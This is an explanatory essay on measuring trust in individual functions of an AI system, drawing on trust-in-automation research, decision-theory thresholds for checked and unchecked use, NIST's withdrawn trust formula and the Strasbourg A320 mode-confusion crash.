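# Measuring How Much Each Function of an AI System Should Be Trusted

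## What it means to trust one function of a system

A function of an AI system is one distinguishable thing the system does, such as translating a letter or booking a flight. A system usually has several functions, and it may do one well and another badly. Users therefore have to decide for each function whether to accept the output, check it first, or do the work by hand. Engineers and psychologists have studied this decision for decades in pilots, plant operators and ships' crews. They call the subject trust in automation, and AI researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary.

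A hypothetical AI office assistant has two functions. It summarises a small firm's mail for the office manager, and it pays suppliers whose invoices arrive in that mail. If a summary leaves out a deadline, the manager can still open the message, but money sent to the wrong account may never be recovered. How reliable each function must be, given these consequences, is a question for decision theory, but answering it first requires defining what it means to trust either function.

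### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A manager who has already read a message takes no risk on its summary, so her good opinion of the summary isn't trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an experiment doesn't measure trust if it only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

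Reliance is the behaviour of using a function's output, with or without checking it. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, with other factors also affecting the outcome. A manager with a meeting in five minutes may rely on summaries she doubts. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off, because starting it takes more effort than it saves. Usage logs are therefore good evidence of reliance but rather poor evidence of trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies of programmers for ignoring the difference. Some of those studies treat the share of AI-written code that developers accept as a measure of their trust, although many developers distrust the accuracy of these tools and adopt them anyway.

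Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Jacovi and colleagues define it relative to a "contract", a specific thing that someone expects the system to do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. The contract includes the context. For example, a medical classifier may do well on samples that resemble its training data but badly on samples with rare features, even though the task looks the same.

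The simplest measure of trustworthiness is reliability, the probability *p* that a function's output is correct on the inputs it receives in use. Reliability doesn't measure whether users can tell when the function is likely to be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues show this with two classifiers that are each right half the time on a two-way choice. One guesses at random, while the other makes most of its errors on a recognisable group of cases. A user who knows this pattern can use the second classifier where it works and ignore it elsewhere.

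The term "warranted trust" is used in two senses. In the sense most useful for judging functions, it is the degree of trust that the evidence about a function supports, regardless of how much people actually trust it. Jacovi and colleagues instead call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks expensive, making the model worse would not change that trust, so it is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. To test whether trust is warranted in this sense, they propose measuring it, secretly improving or handicapping the model, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

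The causal definition describes trust that somebody already has. The evidence-based one also applies to a payments function that nobody at the firm has used yet, so the manager can use it when deciding whether to switch the function on. Its weakness is that evidence can mislead. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers distinguish justified trust, which rests on good indications, from well-grounded trust, which matches what the trusted party can really do. A manager who reads forged performance reports may have justified trust that is not well grounded, while one who guesses the right level of trust by luck has well-grounded trust without justification. Warranted trust in the evidence-based sense is close to justified trust, and its reliability depends on how closely the test cases match the cases that come up in use.

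Researchers have not settled on a definition. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 65 papers and found several competing definitions, sometimes of the same term. One paper computes "appropriate trust" as the fraction of tasks in which people followed a correct prediction or rejected a wrong one. By the distinctions above, this measures reliance, so it can't sensibly be compared with a questionnaire score with the same label.

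Monitoring means watching or checking a function's actions and outputs while it operates. Researchers disagree about how it relates to trust. Lee and See describe trust as replacing supervision where direct observation becomes impractical. In the definition they call the most widely accepted, the organisational psychologists Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. Baltes and colleagues report that some philosophers go further and hold that monitoring excludes trust, because a person who monitors can be disappointed but not betrayed.

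If a manager approves every payment that an AI office assistant prepares, she relies on the assistant to fill in the form and on herself to catch the mistakes. If she lets payments go out and reads the bank statement afterwards, she relies on the assistant for much more. Engineers call the first arrangement "human in the loop", because the process stops until a person acts, and the second "human on the loop", because the process continues while a person watches. One system can use both arrangements for different functions.

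### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, one of three properties Lee and See use to describe how well trust fits a system, is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which leads people to use automation where they shouldn't (misuse), and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads them to reject automation that would have helped (disuse). The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

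Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a translation tool gets 60 percent of sentences right in one language, 75 percent in another and 90 percent in a third, and a user rates her trust in it for those languages at 73, 75 and 77 out of 100. If ratings and accuracies share a scale, which a real study would have to justify, her trust looks perfectly calibrated on average because her mean rating equals the mean accuracy. But her ratings span only 4 points while accuracy spans 30, so she trusts the tool too much in its worst language and too little in its best.

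Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Lee and See call the first kind functional specificity and divide automation into the whole system, its functions, their sub-functions, and modes. Sending payments is a function of the office assistant, and its sub-functions include reading the amount off an invoice and matching a supplier's name to a bank account. The assistant might also have one mode that prepares a payment and waits for approval and another that sends the money at once. A manager whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the reading of amounts, doubt the matching of accounts, and allow the automatic mode only for suppliers the firm has paid before. If her trust has low functional specificity, she judges the assistant as a whole, so a month of good summaries will make her more relaxed about payments.

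Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time. With high temporal specificity, trust changes from moment to moment with the automation's capability, including when the situation affects that capability. With low temporal specificity, trust reflects only the long-run record. If a supplier redesigns its invoices, the payments function may start misreading them at once, and the manager's trust ought to fall before the losses appear in the accounts. The *Royal Majesty* is also an example of low temporal specificity, because the crew kept trusting the navigation system after it had stopped working.

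Lee and See argue that high specificity makes trust more likely to match the capability of the part in use. But they point out that people may need separate information about each level of detail. Finer divisions also leave fewer observations in each division. For example, a firm that pays many invoices a month may have seen the automatic mode handle a foreign supplier only once or twice.

### Dividing an aircraft into functions

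Someone has to decide where one function ends and the next begins. Johnson's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements* (2016), did this for a hypothetical unmanned reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft would replace a helicopter crew that flies out from a warship, beyond radio range, to find and identify other vessels. Sailors on the ship could not watch it work and would learn what it had found only from a "contact report" sent once it was back in range.

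Johnson drew the mission as a series of block diagrams (search the area, detect objects, track them, identify them) and split each block until a designer could assign every step to a person, hardware or software. This produced 37 functions for the core of the mission. In 12 of them, which Johnson calls reasoning functions, the software takes over something a crew member would have done by thinking. The other 25 store, measure or calculate. Johnson separated the two groups because software may reach a conclusion by a path quite unlike a person's, so a user cannot fill in the missing steps from experience.

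For each group, Johnson asked what the sailors would need to know about the function's purpose, process and performance. Lee and See use these terms for why designers built the automation, how it works, and how well it does its job.

| Group | Number of functions | Example | What the sailors need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning: database | 10 | Look up the area to search | Which mission's data the aircraft used |
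| Non-reasoning: equation | 6 | Calculate a vessel's speed | Whether the sensors were working |
| Non-reasoning: sensor | 9 | Receive a radar return | What the sensors can do, from training, and whether they were working |
| Reasoning: optimisation | 3 | Choose a search pattern | The chosen pattern and the factors that decided it |
| Reasoning: image recognition | 5 | Identify a vessel from a picture | The picture, the features used, and the stored data they matched |
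| Reasoning: comparison | 4 | Merge data from two sensors | Which data the software merged, and why |

The functions' trust needs differ a good deal. Speed is distance divided by time, so a sailor who knows that the sensors were working has no reason to ask how it was calculated. A search pattern needs more explanation, because "best" might mean the quickest pattern, the one that covers the most sea or the one that keeps the aircraft farthest from danger, and the captain might not choose the same meaning as the designer. Johnson also wanted the report to leave out some things, such as a complete list of the vessels that might match a sighting, which would only confuse people. The function that compiles the report is designed not to reason, because if the software chose what to mention, the sailors would also need an explanation of what it left out.

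Nobody built the aircraft or tried the proposed reports on a crew, and the grouping of functions rests on one officer's judgement. The analysis also yields requirements for information but none for reliability. For example, it establishes that the aircraft must send the picture, but not how often the identification has to be right. The functions also depend on one another. The reasoning functions use calculated speeds and courses, so a faulty radar would spoil several of them at once. Office software built on a language model is harder to divide into functions, because the same model may write the summaries and pick out the payee, and users have no block diagram to consult.

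### Why one score for the whole assistant misleads

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much research still records trust as a single global rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability that changes over time. Suppose the evidence supports a lot of trust in the assistant's summaries and little in its payments. If the manager gives one score in the middle, it is too low for the summaries and too high for the payments. More likely, her score mostly reflects the summaries, because she reads them all day and sees a payment only occasionally. Her score could also stay the same while the summaries improve and the payments get worse.

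The two functions also call for different judgements. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, when an AI agent sends an email or changes a file, the user must judge both whether it should have acted and whether the result is correct. A payment with the right amount and account number can still be a mistake if the firm was disputing the invoice.

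A single score can also mislead in another way, which is easy to confuse with this one. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Displaying three made people see the assistant as more versatile, but the effects on perceived intelligence and trust did not survive statistical correction. Their paper, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, warns that an overall trust score can hide differences between three judgements about the same assistant: whether it is good at its job (ability), whether it keeps to acceptable principles (integrity), and whether it is on the user's side (benevolence). These judgements concern the assistant as a whole, so a manager who measured all three would still not know whether to let it pay invoices.

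The global score is useful, but it can't replace separate judgements of each function. A firm that is choosing whether to install the assistant makes one decision about the whole product. Functions that share a model, a vendor or a set of passwords can also fail together, so a bad summary may be evidence about payments. When people let one failure lower their trust in everything else, researchers call it system-wide trust. But Lee and See found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust in the literature on trust between people, and there is no obvious reason to expect a more reliable one with software.

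The manager needs three quantities to judge the payments function by itself, and no agreed index combines them. The first, the trust threshold, is the reliability above which a given form of reliance, such as letting payments go out without approval, is better than its alternatives. It depends on what errors and checks cost the firm, not on the assistant's record. The second, functional ambiguity, is uncertainty about which function is active, where it works, or what counts as success. For example, if the manager types "deal with this invoice", she may not know whether she will get a summary or a bank transfer. The third is the amount of monitoring, meaning how many payments she has to watch, and how closely, before the evidence supports checking fewer of them. Ambiguity increases the monitoring needed, because a payment she has watched counts as evidence only if it came from the same function,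 in the same conditions, as the payments she is about to stop checking.

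## Decision theory and the reliability a function needs

For each function of her assistant, the office manager can leave it off, use it and check every output, or use it without checking. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, compares these options by expected value, each option's average result over many cases. Each trust threshold is the reliability at which one option's expected value rises above another's.

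Besides the reliability *p*, the calculation needs four quantities. A correct output adds a value of *G*, and an uncaught error subtracts *L*. A check subtracts *c*, mostly for the manager's time, and catches a share *d* of the errors. To keep the algebra short, we assume that a caught error is worth 0, because the manager throws the output away, and that leaving the function off is also worth 0.

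### Deriving the thresholds

Without checks, the manager gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*. Each output is therefore worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and using the function is at least as good as leaving it off when

*p* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The reliability a function needs to break even depends only on the ratio of *L*, the loss from an error, to *G*, the gain from a correct output. If *L* is four times *G*, the function has to be right four times out of five.

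With checks, only a share 1 − *d* of the errors gets through, but the manager pays *c* for every output, right or wrong. The expected value becomes *pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*. Compared with unchecked use, she saves (1 − *p*)*dL* in prevented losses and spends *c*, so checking is better when

*p* < 1 − *c* / (*dL*)

Checks catch fewer errors when a function is more reliable, but each check costs the same. Above this threshold, the manager spends more on checking than the errors would have cost her.

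Checked use is at least as good as leaving the function off when *pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c* ≥ 0, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ ((1 − *d*)*L* + *c*) / ((1 − *d*)*L* + *G*)

If the checks are good enough, this threshold is lower than the one for unchecked use, and a function whose reliability falls between the two is worth using only under supervision.

### The office assistant's thresholds

This example uses invented numbers. A correct summary and a correct payment are each worth 1, and a check costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of errors. A bad summary costs only 4 because the manager can usually still find the original message, while a wrong payment costs 999. The last row of the table repeats the calculation for payments with much weaker checks.

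| Function | *L* | *d* | Leave off when *p* is | Use with checks when *p* is | Rely unchecked when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 4 | 0.8 | below 0.556 | 0.556 to 0.9375 | above 0.9375 |
| Payments | 999 | 0.8 | below 0.9960 | 0.9960 to 0.99975 | above 0.99975 |
| Payments, weak checks | 999 | 0.136 | below 0.999 | never | above 0.999 |

A summariser that is right 95 percent of the time is reliable enough to use unchecked, but a payments function with the same record should not be used at all. Even if the manager checked every transfer, the firm would lose, on average, about nine times the value of a correct payment on each one. The payments function is worth using with checks when it errs less than about once in 250 payments, and without them when it errs less than about once in 4,000.

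The last row uses a detection rate of 0.136, which people reached in an experiment on monitoring automation. At that rate, checking is better than unchecked use only if reliability is below 0.9985, and better than leaving the function off only if reliability is above 0.9991. No reliability meets both conditions, so checking is never the best option. Leaving the function off is best below a reliability of 0.999, and using it unchecked is best above that.

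Weak checks are dangerous mainly when the firm believes they are strong. Suppose the payments function is right 99.7 percent of the time, and the firm switches it on because the manager must approve each transfer. The firm gains about 0.2 per payment if she catches 80 percent of the errors but loses about 1.8 per payment if she catches 13.6 percent, even though she has to approve every transfer in both cases.

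How good do checks have to be? They are the best option at some reliability only if

*c* < *dLG* / (*L* + *G*)

The reason is that at the break-even reliability for unchecked use, errors cost an average of *LG*/(*L* + *G*) per output, and checks remove a share *d* of that cost. The condition requires catching just over 20 percent of errors for payments and 25 percent for summaries. It's a little surprising that payments, where errors cost more, need no better checking than summaries by this test. When *L* is very large, a function must be so reliable to break even that the average loss per output is close to *G*, whatever a single error costs. A check that costs a fifth of *G* then has to catch about a fifth of the errors.

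### When the person could do the job instead

Leaving the function off is rarely worth exactly 0, because the manager can usually do the task herself. If doing so is worth *V*, unchecked use has to beat *V*, and the threshold rises to

*p* ≥ (*L* + *V*) / (*L* + *G*)

With *V* at 0.5, the threshold for unchecked summaries rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the threshold for unchecked payments rises from 0.999 to 0.9995. These thresholds compare unchecked use with doing the work by hand, so checking may still be better than either. If the manager corrects the errors she catches, a caught error also has some value, so the table slightly understates the benefit of checking.

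*V* depends on how good the manager is at the task. Say she gets a share *q* of payments right and spends effort worth *h* on each. Then *V* equals *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *h*, and substituting this into the threshold reduces it to

*p* ≥ *q* − *h* / (*L* + *G*)

The function should be at least as reliable as the person, minus an allowance for the effort it saves. If *h* is 0.2, the allowance is 4 percentage points for summaries but only 0.02 of a point for payments. With high stakes, then, convenience justifies almost no loss of reliability. (If *V* comes out negative, she should compare the function with leaving the job undone.)

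Psychologists found a similar comparison in people's behaviour before anyone applied it to AI assistants. Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments in which operators could run a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or through automatic controllers. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In the second experiment, a statistical model built from these ratings and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in their use of the three controllers. A 1994 article by Lee and Moray with the same title concluded that operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and manual control when it didn't.

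In the notation above, trust roughly corresponds to the operator's belief about *p*, and self-confidence to the belief about *q*. A rating isn't a probability, so a trust score one point above a confidence score doesn't show that the operator thinks the machine is more reliable. The model also needed the individual biases, which in the third experiment corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. Two operators with the same beliefs about *p* and *q* might therefore make different choices.

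Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found a bias in the same kind of plant when they introduced disturbances that made manual control harder. This lowered *q*, so operators should have become more willing to use the automation. Very few switched to it, even when keeping manual control led to a catastrophic failure. But when faults disabled the automatic control, operators did switch to manual control. Effort doesn't explain the difference, because entering a manual command took as many keystrokes as engaging the automation. People may therefore follow the rule quite well when the automation gets worse but badly when their own performance does.

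Trust also lags behind performance. In the first experiment of the thesis, a fault affected trust over several trials. Even an operator who correctly compares trust with self-confidence may therefore be using an estimate of *p* from before the fault, or one that is still too low after the repair.

### Trust compared with perceived risk

In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed a different comparison, in which a person weighs trust against the risk they perceive in the situation and acts on the trust if it is greater. Perceived risk here means the person's beliefs about possible gains and losses, apart from the relationship with the trusted party. A manager may trust the assistant equally on a £20 invoice and a £20,000 one, but let it pay only the first.

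The threshold formula can express this if trust is a belief about *p* and perceived risk is a belief about (*L* + *V*)/(*L* + *G*). Two managers who agree about the assistant's reliability can then disagree about using it because they disagree about how bad a mistake would be. The formula expresses both trust and perceived risk as probabilities, which the 1995 proposal doesn't do. In that proposal, trust also includes judgements of the other party's goodwill and principles, and it isn't obvious how to convert goodwill into a probability.

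Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, adapted the idea to AI in *Trust Us*. They compare the possible outcomes with the AI's help to those without it, and call the second set the risk. In their example, a driver on a motorway has an outdated navigation system that suggests a detour on local roads. Staying on the motorway will very probably get the driver to work slightly early, while the detour could get them there early or late. The driver may assess the navigation system with perfect accuracy and still wrongly take the detour, because they have little confidence in their own ability to find the way.

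That mistake is about *V*, and it shows why well-calibrated trust isn't enough for good decisions. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore define trust as appropriate when the person makes the decision that the actual outcomes favour. This definition requires an estimate of how well people do without the AI, which an accuracy test of the AI alone doesn't provide.

The two accounts are easy to confuse because they use the word "risk" in opposite ways. For Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, more risk is a reason not to rely on the other party. In the driving example, a traffic jam on the motorway makes the "risk" side worse, which is a reason to follow the navigation system. In the formula, the first kind of risk is mostly a high *L*, and the second is a low *V*.

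Both accounts also end in a yes-or-no decision to trust. Lee and See point out that treating reliance as binary is a simplification, since it is often a matter of degree. Checked use matters as a third option for the assistant because it is the best one for a payments function that is right 99.9 percent of the time, provided the checks are good. In a yes-or-no model, the manager's approval of each payment would have to count as either trust or distrust.

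### The trust formula in NIST's 2021 draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, published a proposal for putting a number on a user's trust. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report numbered NISTIR 8332, wrote the trust of user *u* in system *s* for action or context *a* as

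*T*(*u*, *s*, *a*) = *UTP*(*u*) × *PST*(*u*, *s*, *a*)

*UTP* (user trust potential) represents the user's own characteristics, such as personality, age and experience with AI. *PST* (perceived system trustworthiness) is a usability score multiplied by a score for perceived technical trustworthiness. Because the formula includes *a*, the same user can trust two functions of one system to different degrees.

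The technical score combines nine characteristics. The user rates how much each one matters in the context, and dividing each rating by the sum of all nine gives that characteristic's weight. The score is the sum of *p<sub>c</sub>* × *m<sub>c</sub>* / *r* over the nine characteristics, where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the weight of characteristic *c* (not a reliability), *m<sub>c</sub>* is its measured value and *r* is the risk of the context on a scale from 1 to 10.

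Stanton and Jensen illustrate this with two invented users. A doctor receives diagnoses in a critical care unit, with a risk of 10, and a student receives music recommendations on a college campus, with a risk of 2.

| Characteristic | Doctor's rating (1–10) | Diagnosis system's value | Student's rating (1–10) | Music system's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
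| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

Both systems are 90 percent accurate, but accuracy contributes 0.092 to the music system's score and only 0.011 to the diagnosis system's. (The second figure should be 0.012, because the draft gives the weight, 9 divided by 65, as 0.1238 instead of 0.138.) The draft calculates only accuracy's contribution. Adding up all nine characteristics gives 0.288 for the music system and 0.074 for the diagnosis system. Before the division by risk, the diagnosis system had the higher score, 0.736 against 0.576.

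When NIST announced the draft, it sensibly observed that skipping a bad song is easy, while relying on a cancer diagnosis that is only 90 percent accurate is far riskier. The first threshold formula supports this distinction, since 90 percent reliability justifies unchecked use over no use only if an error does no more than nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. But NIST's comparison omits how accurate doctors would be without the system. If they were right 85 percent of the time, a system that was right 90 percent of the time would improve their diagnoses, however high the stakes.

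Dividing by risk gives odd results at the extremes. A flawless diagnosis system, with 100 percent on every characteristic, can score no more than 0.1, the same as a music system with 20 percent on every characteristic. In the decision model, by contrast, higher stakes raise the reliability a function needs, but a function that never errs is worth *G* however large *L* is.

Adding the characteristics together also lets a good score on one make up for a very low score on another. If the accuracy of the diagnosis system fell from 90 percent to zero, the system would keep 83 percent of its technical score, even though no doctor would use it. A minimum value for each characteristic would prevent this, but the formula doesn't set any.

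The formula is meant to describe how much people trust a system, not how much they should, and the draft describes its multiplications as illustrative. People might be that wary of a flawless machine in a hospital, but nobody had tested this. Stanton asked other scientists for experiments to validate the ideas, and the draft lists "How do you rate Risk?" among its open research questions. The manager couldn't use the formula to set a rule for payments anyway, because it doesn't specify how high a score must be to justify relying on the function.

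The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, replied to the draft in *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022). It noted that the draft listed a table of definitions in its contents but never defined its nine characteristics. It also objected that the formula accounts for only one user. A doctor uses the diagnosis system on behalf of a patient, who may trust the doctor less than the doctor trusts the system. The same problem affects *L*. If the doctor sets the threshold by how much the doctor would lose from an error, it will be too low for the patient. The institute proposed adding loyalty as a characteristic, because a system that serves the hospital might favour cheaper care over better care.

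NIST took comments until 30 July 2021 and said its authors would review them before publishing a final version. On 4 January 2023 it withdrew the document, which was still a draft, so the formula is best read as an abandoned proposal. Three weeks later NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, which it describes as voluntary. According to the National Law Review, the framework lists characteristics of trustworthy AI that include several of the nine, such as reliability, safety and explainability. Given the timing, the framework may have replaced the draft, but NIST gave no reason and named no successor in the withdrawal notice.

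### Unknown costs, rare disasters and uneven reliability

The threshold formulas look precise because the example supplies every number. A real manager has to estimate *p*, which is a statistical problem itself, and she may know even less about the costs. If a wrong payment costs 99 times what a correct one is worth, unchecked use breaks even at one error in 100. If it costs 9,999 times as much, the limit is one in 10,000. If she finds the two figures equally likely, she should use their average, 5,049, which allows one error in 5,050, so uncertainty about the cost puts her limit close to the stricter one rather than halfway between the two.

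Wisniewski and colleagues suggest that researchers can often just rank outcomes, for example as good or bad. A ranking is enough to sort decisions in an experiment where one option is plainly better, but it can't produce a threshold, because the threshold depends on how much worse the bad outcome is.

Another approach, called satisficing, is to accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) traces it to Herbert Simon's work on administration in the 1940s. The manager might decide to tolerate one wrong payment a year. This is easier than estimating the cost of an error, but it still implies a cost. If the firm makes 1,000 payments a year and she relies on the function unchecked, her limit is the break-even point for an error that costs 999 times the value of a correct payment.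 She can check the limit by asking whether an error would cost about that much.

Rare disasters are a harder problem, because *L* is an average over errors whose costs may differ greatly. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 payment errors cost 4 each, for an apology and a late fee, and the other empties the firm's account and costs 995,004. The average is still 999. But a manager who had seen 50 errors would have a 95 percent chance of having seen only the cheap kind. She would then put *L* at 4 and set the threshold for unchecked use at 0.8 when it should be 0.999.

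The same problem affects *d*. If her checks catch 80 percent of errors but never the disastrous kind, they prevent only about 0.3 percent of the losses. The formula should use the share of losses that checks prevent, which equals the share of errors they catch only if the missed errors are no worse than the rest.

Even with the right average, a firm that decides by expected value assumes that it will survive a disaster and collect the later gains. At a reliability of 0.9998, unchecked payments would earn the firm 0.8 each on average. Over 100,000 payments, they would also carry a 2 percent chance of emptying the account. An owner who couldn't recover from that might reasonably refuse to leave payments unchecked, although the expected value is positive.

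Limiting the loss may be easier than raising the reliability. If the bank blocked any transfer that could cost the firm more than 1,000, the average cost of an error would fall from 999 to about 5, and the threshold for unchecked use would fall from 0.999 to about 0.83. This assumes the limit rarely blocks a payment the firm needs to make.

Finally, *p* may vary between inputs. Wang and Pinto describe an early computational model that represents trust as a probability distribution over whether the system's actions are correct, given the system and the situation. In that model, people go wrong because they don't understand which conditions make the system perform well or badly, not because they trust it too much or too little in general.

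Suppose 95 percent of the invoices the payments function handles come from familiar suppliers, where it is right 99.99 percent of the time, and 5 percent come from new ones, where it is right 98 percent of the time. Its overall reliability is 0.9989. At that reliability, and with checks that catch 80 percent of errors, the manager should check every payment according to the table, which is worth an average of 0.58 per invoice. She would do better to treat the two groups separately, letting familiar payments through unchecked and switching the function off for new suppliers, which is worth 0.855 per invoice.

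Separate thresholds help only if she can tell the groups apart before the payment goes out. A forged invoice with a familiar supplier's name would go through unchecked, because she based the rule for that supplier on its genuine invoices.

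## Formal measures of how ambiguous a function is

The threshold formulas assume that the manager knows which function she is using, which inputs it handles well and what a correct output looks like, but she may be unsure of any of these. An instruction such as "deal with this invoice" doesn't specify which function to use. She may know that the payments function makes one error in a thousand but not which invoices it tends to get wrong. And she might call a summary good when the firm's owner calls it bad because it omits the discount for early payment. Functional ambiguity covers all these cases, but each needs its own measure, and extra checking helps with some much more than with others.

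Ambiguity is different from low reliability. The classifier that was right only half the time was still useful to anyone who knew its pattern of errors. A payments function that gets one in 10,000 invoices wrong, with no pattern, is far more reliable, but the manager can't predict which ones.

Decision theorists use the word "ambiguity" differently, to mean not knowing the probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. An unused payments function resembles the urn with the unknown mix. Counting its successes and failures will gradually reveal its error rate, but may not reduce its functional ambiguity. After 100,000 payments, the manager may know the rate very precisely and still be unable to tell which payment will go wrong.

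### Which mode is active: the Strasbourg crash

Mode confusion occurs when a person misunderstands which mode a machine is in, and it can cause a sensible command to have a disastrous result. The human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it in airline pilots in the 1990s, mostly under the names "mode error" and "mode awareness".

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg at night in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft started its descent in the right place but went down at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. It hit the ground within about a minute.

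The A320's pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a push-button switched between them. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, reports that the captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees. The window would have shown this as "-3.3" in angle mode, whereas "-33" in vertical speed mode meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

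The leading explanation is therefore that the crew entered the angle as if it were a speed. The Commission of Investigation could not establish this with certainty, but considered it "quite probable" that the pilots either misunderstood the mode, because they forgot to switch or the switch didn't take effect, or mechanically dialled in the number from the briefing. It considered a fault in the control unit very improbable. *Mental Model*, a training module on automation, treats the mode error as settled, though the inquiry did not. The module also explains that designers share controls in this way to save space and reduce clutter on the panel.

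If the leading explanation is right, the autopilot was perfectly reliable in the narrow sense that it held the descent rate it received. In a log, the commanded and actual descent rates would have matched closely until the impact. The crossed bars that guide a pilot along the selected path stayed centred because the aircraft was following its command. Pilots read centred bars as a sign that all is well, so the display reassured the crew.

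The window showed the active mode, but in letters much smaller than the numbers, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front. Airbus expected pilots to confirm the mode on another display, where a white box marked any change for ten seconds. A pilot had to look almost straight at that display to read it. A crew that had forgotten to switch modes would have had to notice that the box showed the wrong mode. If the switch hadn't taken effect, they would have had to notice that an expected change was missing. The main flight display didn't show the selected descent value.

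The crash had other causes besides the confusing display. The two pilots had 162 and 61 hours of experience on the A320, barely spoke to each other, skipped the height checks and concentrated on lining up with the runway. The commission also found at least two earlier incidents very much like the probable mix-up at Strasbourg. Neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had known about them. In two similar cases, a ground-proximity alarm had alerted the crew that they were not in the mode they thought, but the Air Inter aircraft had no such alarm. At least one other airline had already banned its crews from using the angle mode because it didn't want to pay for the extra training.

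According to the FAA, the display was changed after the accident to show a vertical speed of this size as "-3300". This made the modes easier to tell apart without making the autopilot more accurate.

The crash shows why the office manager has to compare an action with her intention, preferably before it happens. If she only compares the payment with the invoice, she will approve an accurate payment that she never meant to make. Mode ambiguity also makes her record of past payments an unreliable reason to check less, because she can't tell which mode produced each payment. A simple way to measure this ambiguity would be to interrupt users at random moments, ask which mode is active and record how often they are wrong.

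### Where the function works: error boundaries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies people who receive a recommendation from an AI system and decide whether to accept it. To decide well, a person needs to know the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong.

An error boundary is parsimonious if it has a simple description. A medical model that errs only on older patients with high blood pressure has a more parsimonious boundary than one that also errs on younger patients with low blood pressure. In logical notation, the first boundary is a single conjunction (old *and* high pressure), while the second is two conjunctions joined by an "or".

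Stochasticity is how much chance remains once a person knows the description. If the model errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, the boundary is not stochastic. If it gets a tenth of those patients right, the boundary is somewhat stochastic, because a person can no longer tell from the description whether a given answer is wrong. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons for this. A model may trade accuracy on a few borderline cases for a simpler general rule, the outcome itself may be partly unpredictable, or the person may see different features from the model. For example, if the payments function fails on low-resolution scans and the manager sees only the supplier's name and the amount, the errors will look random to her although they have a definite cause.

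To test how these properties affect people, Bansal and colleagues built a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so by the first threshold formula, accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was at least 80 percent likely to be right. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed. Each version of the game had 25 players from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

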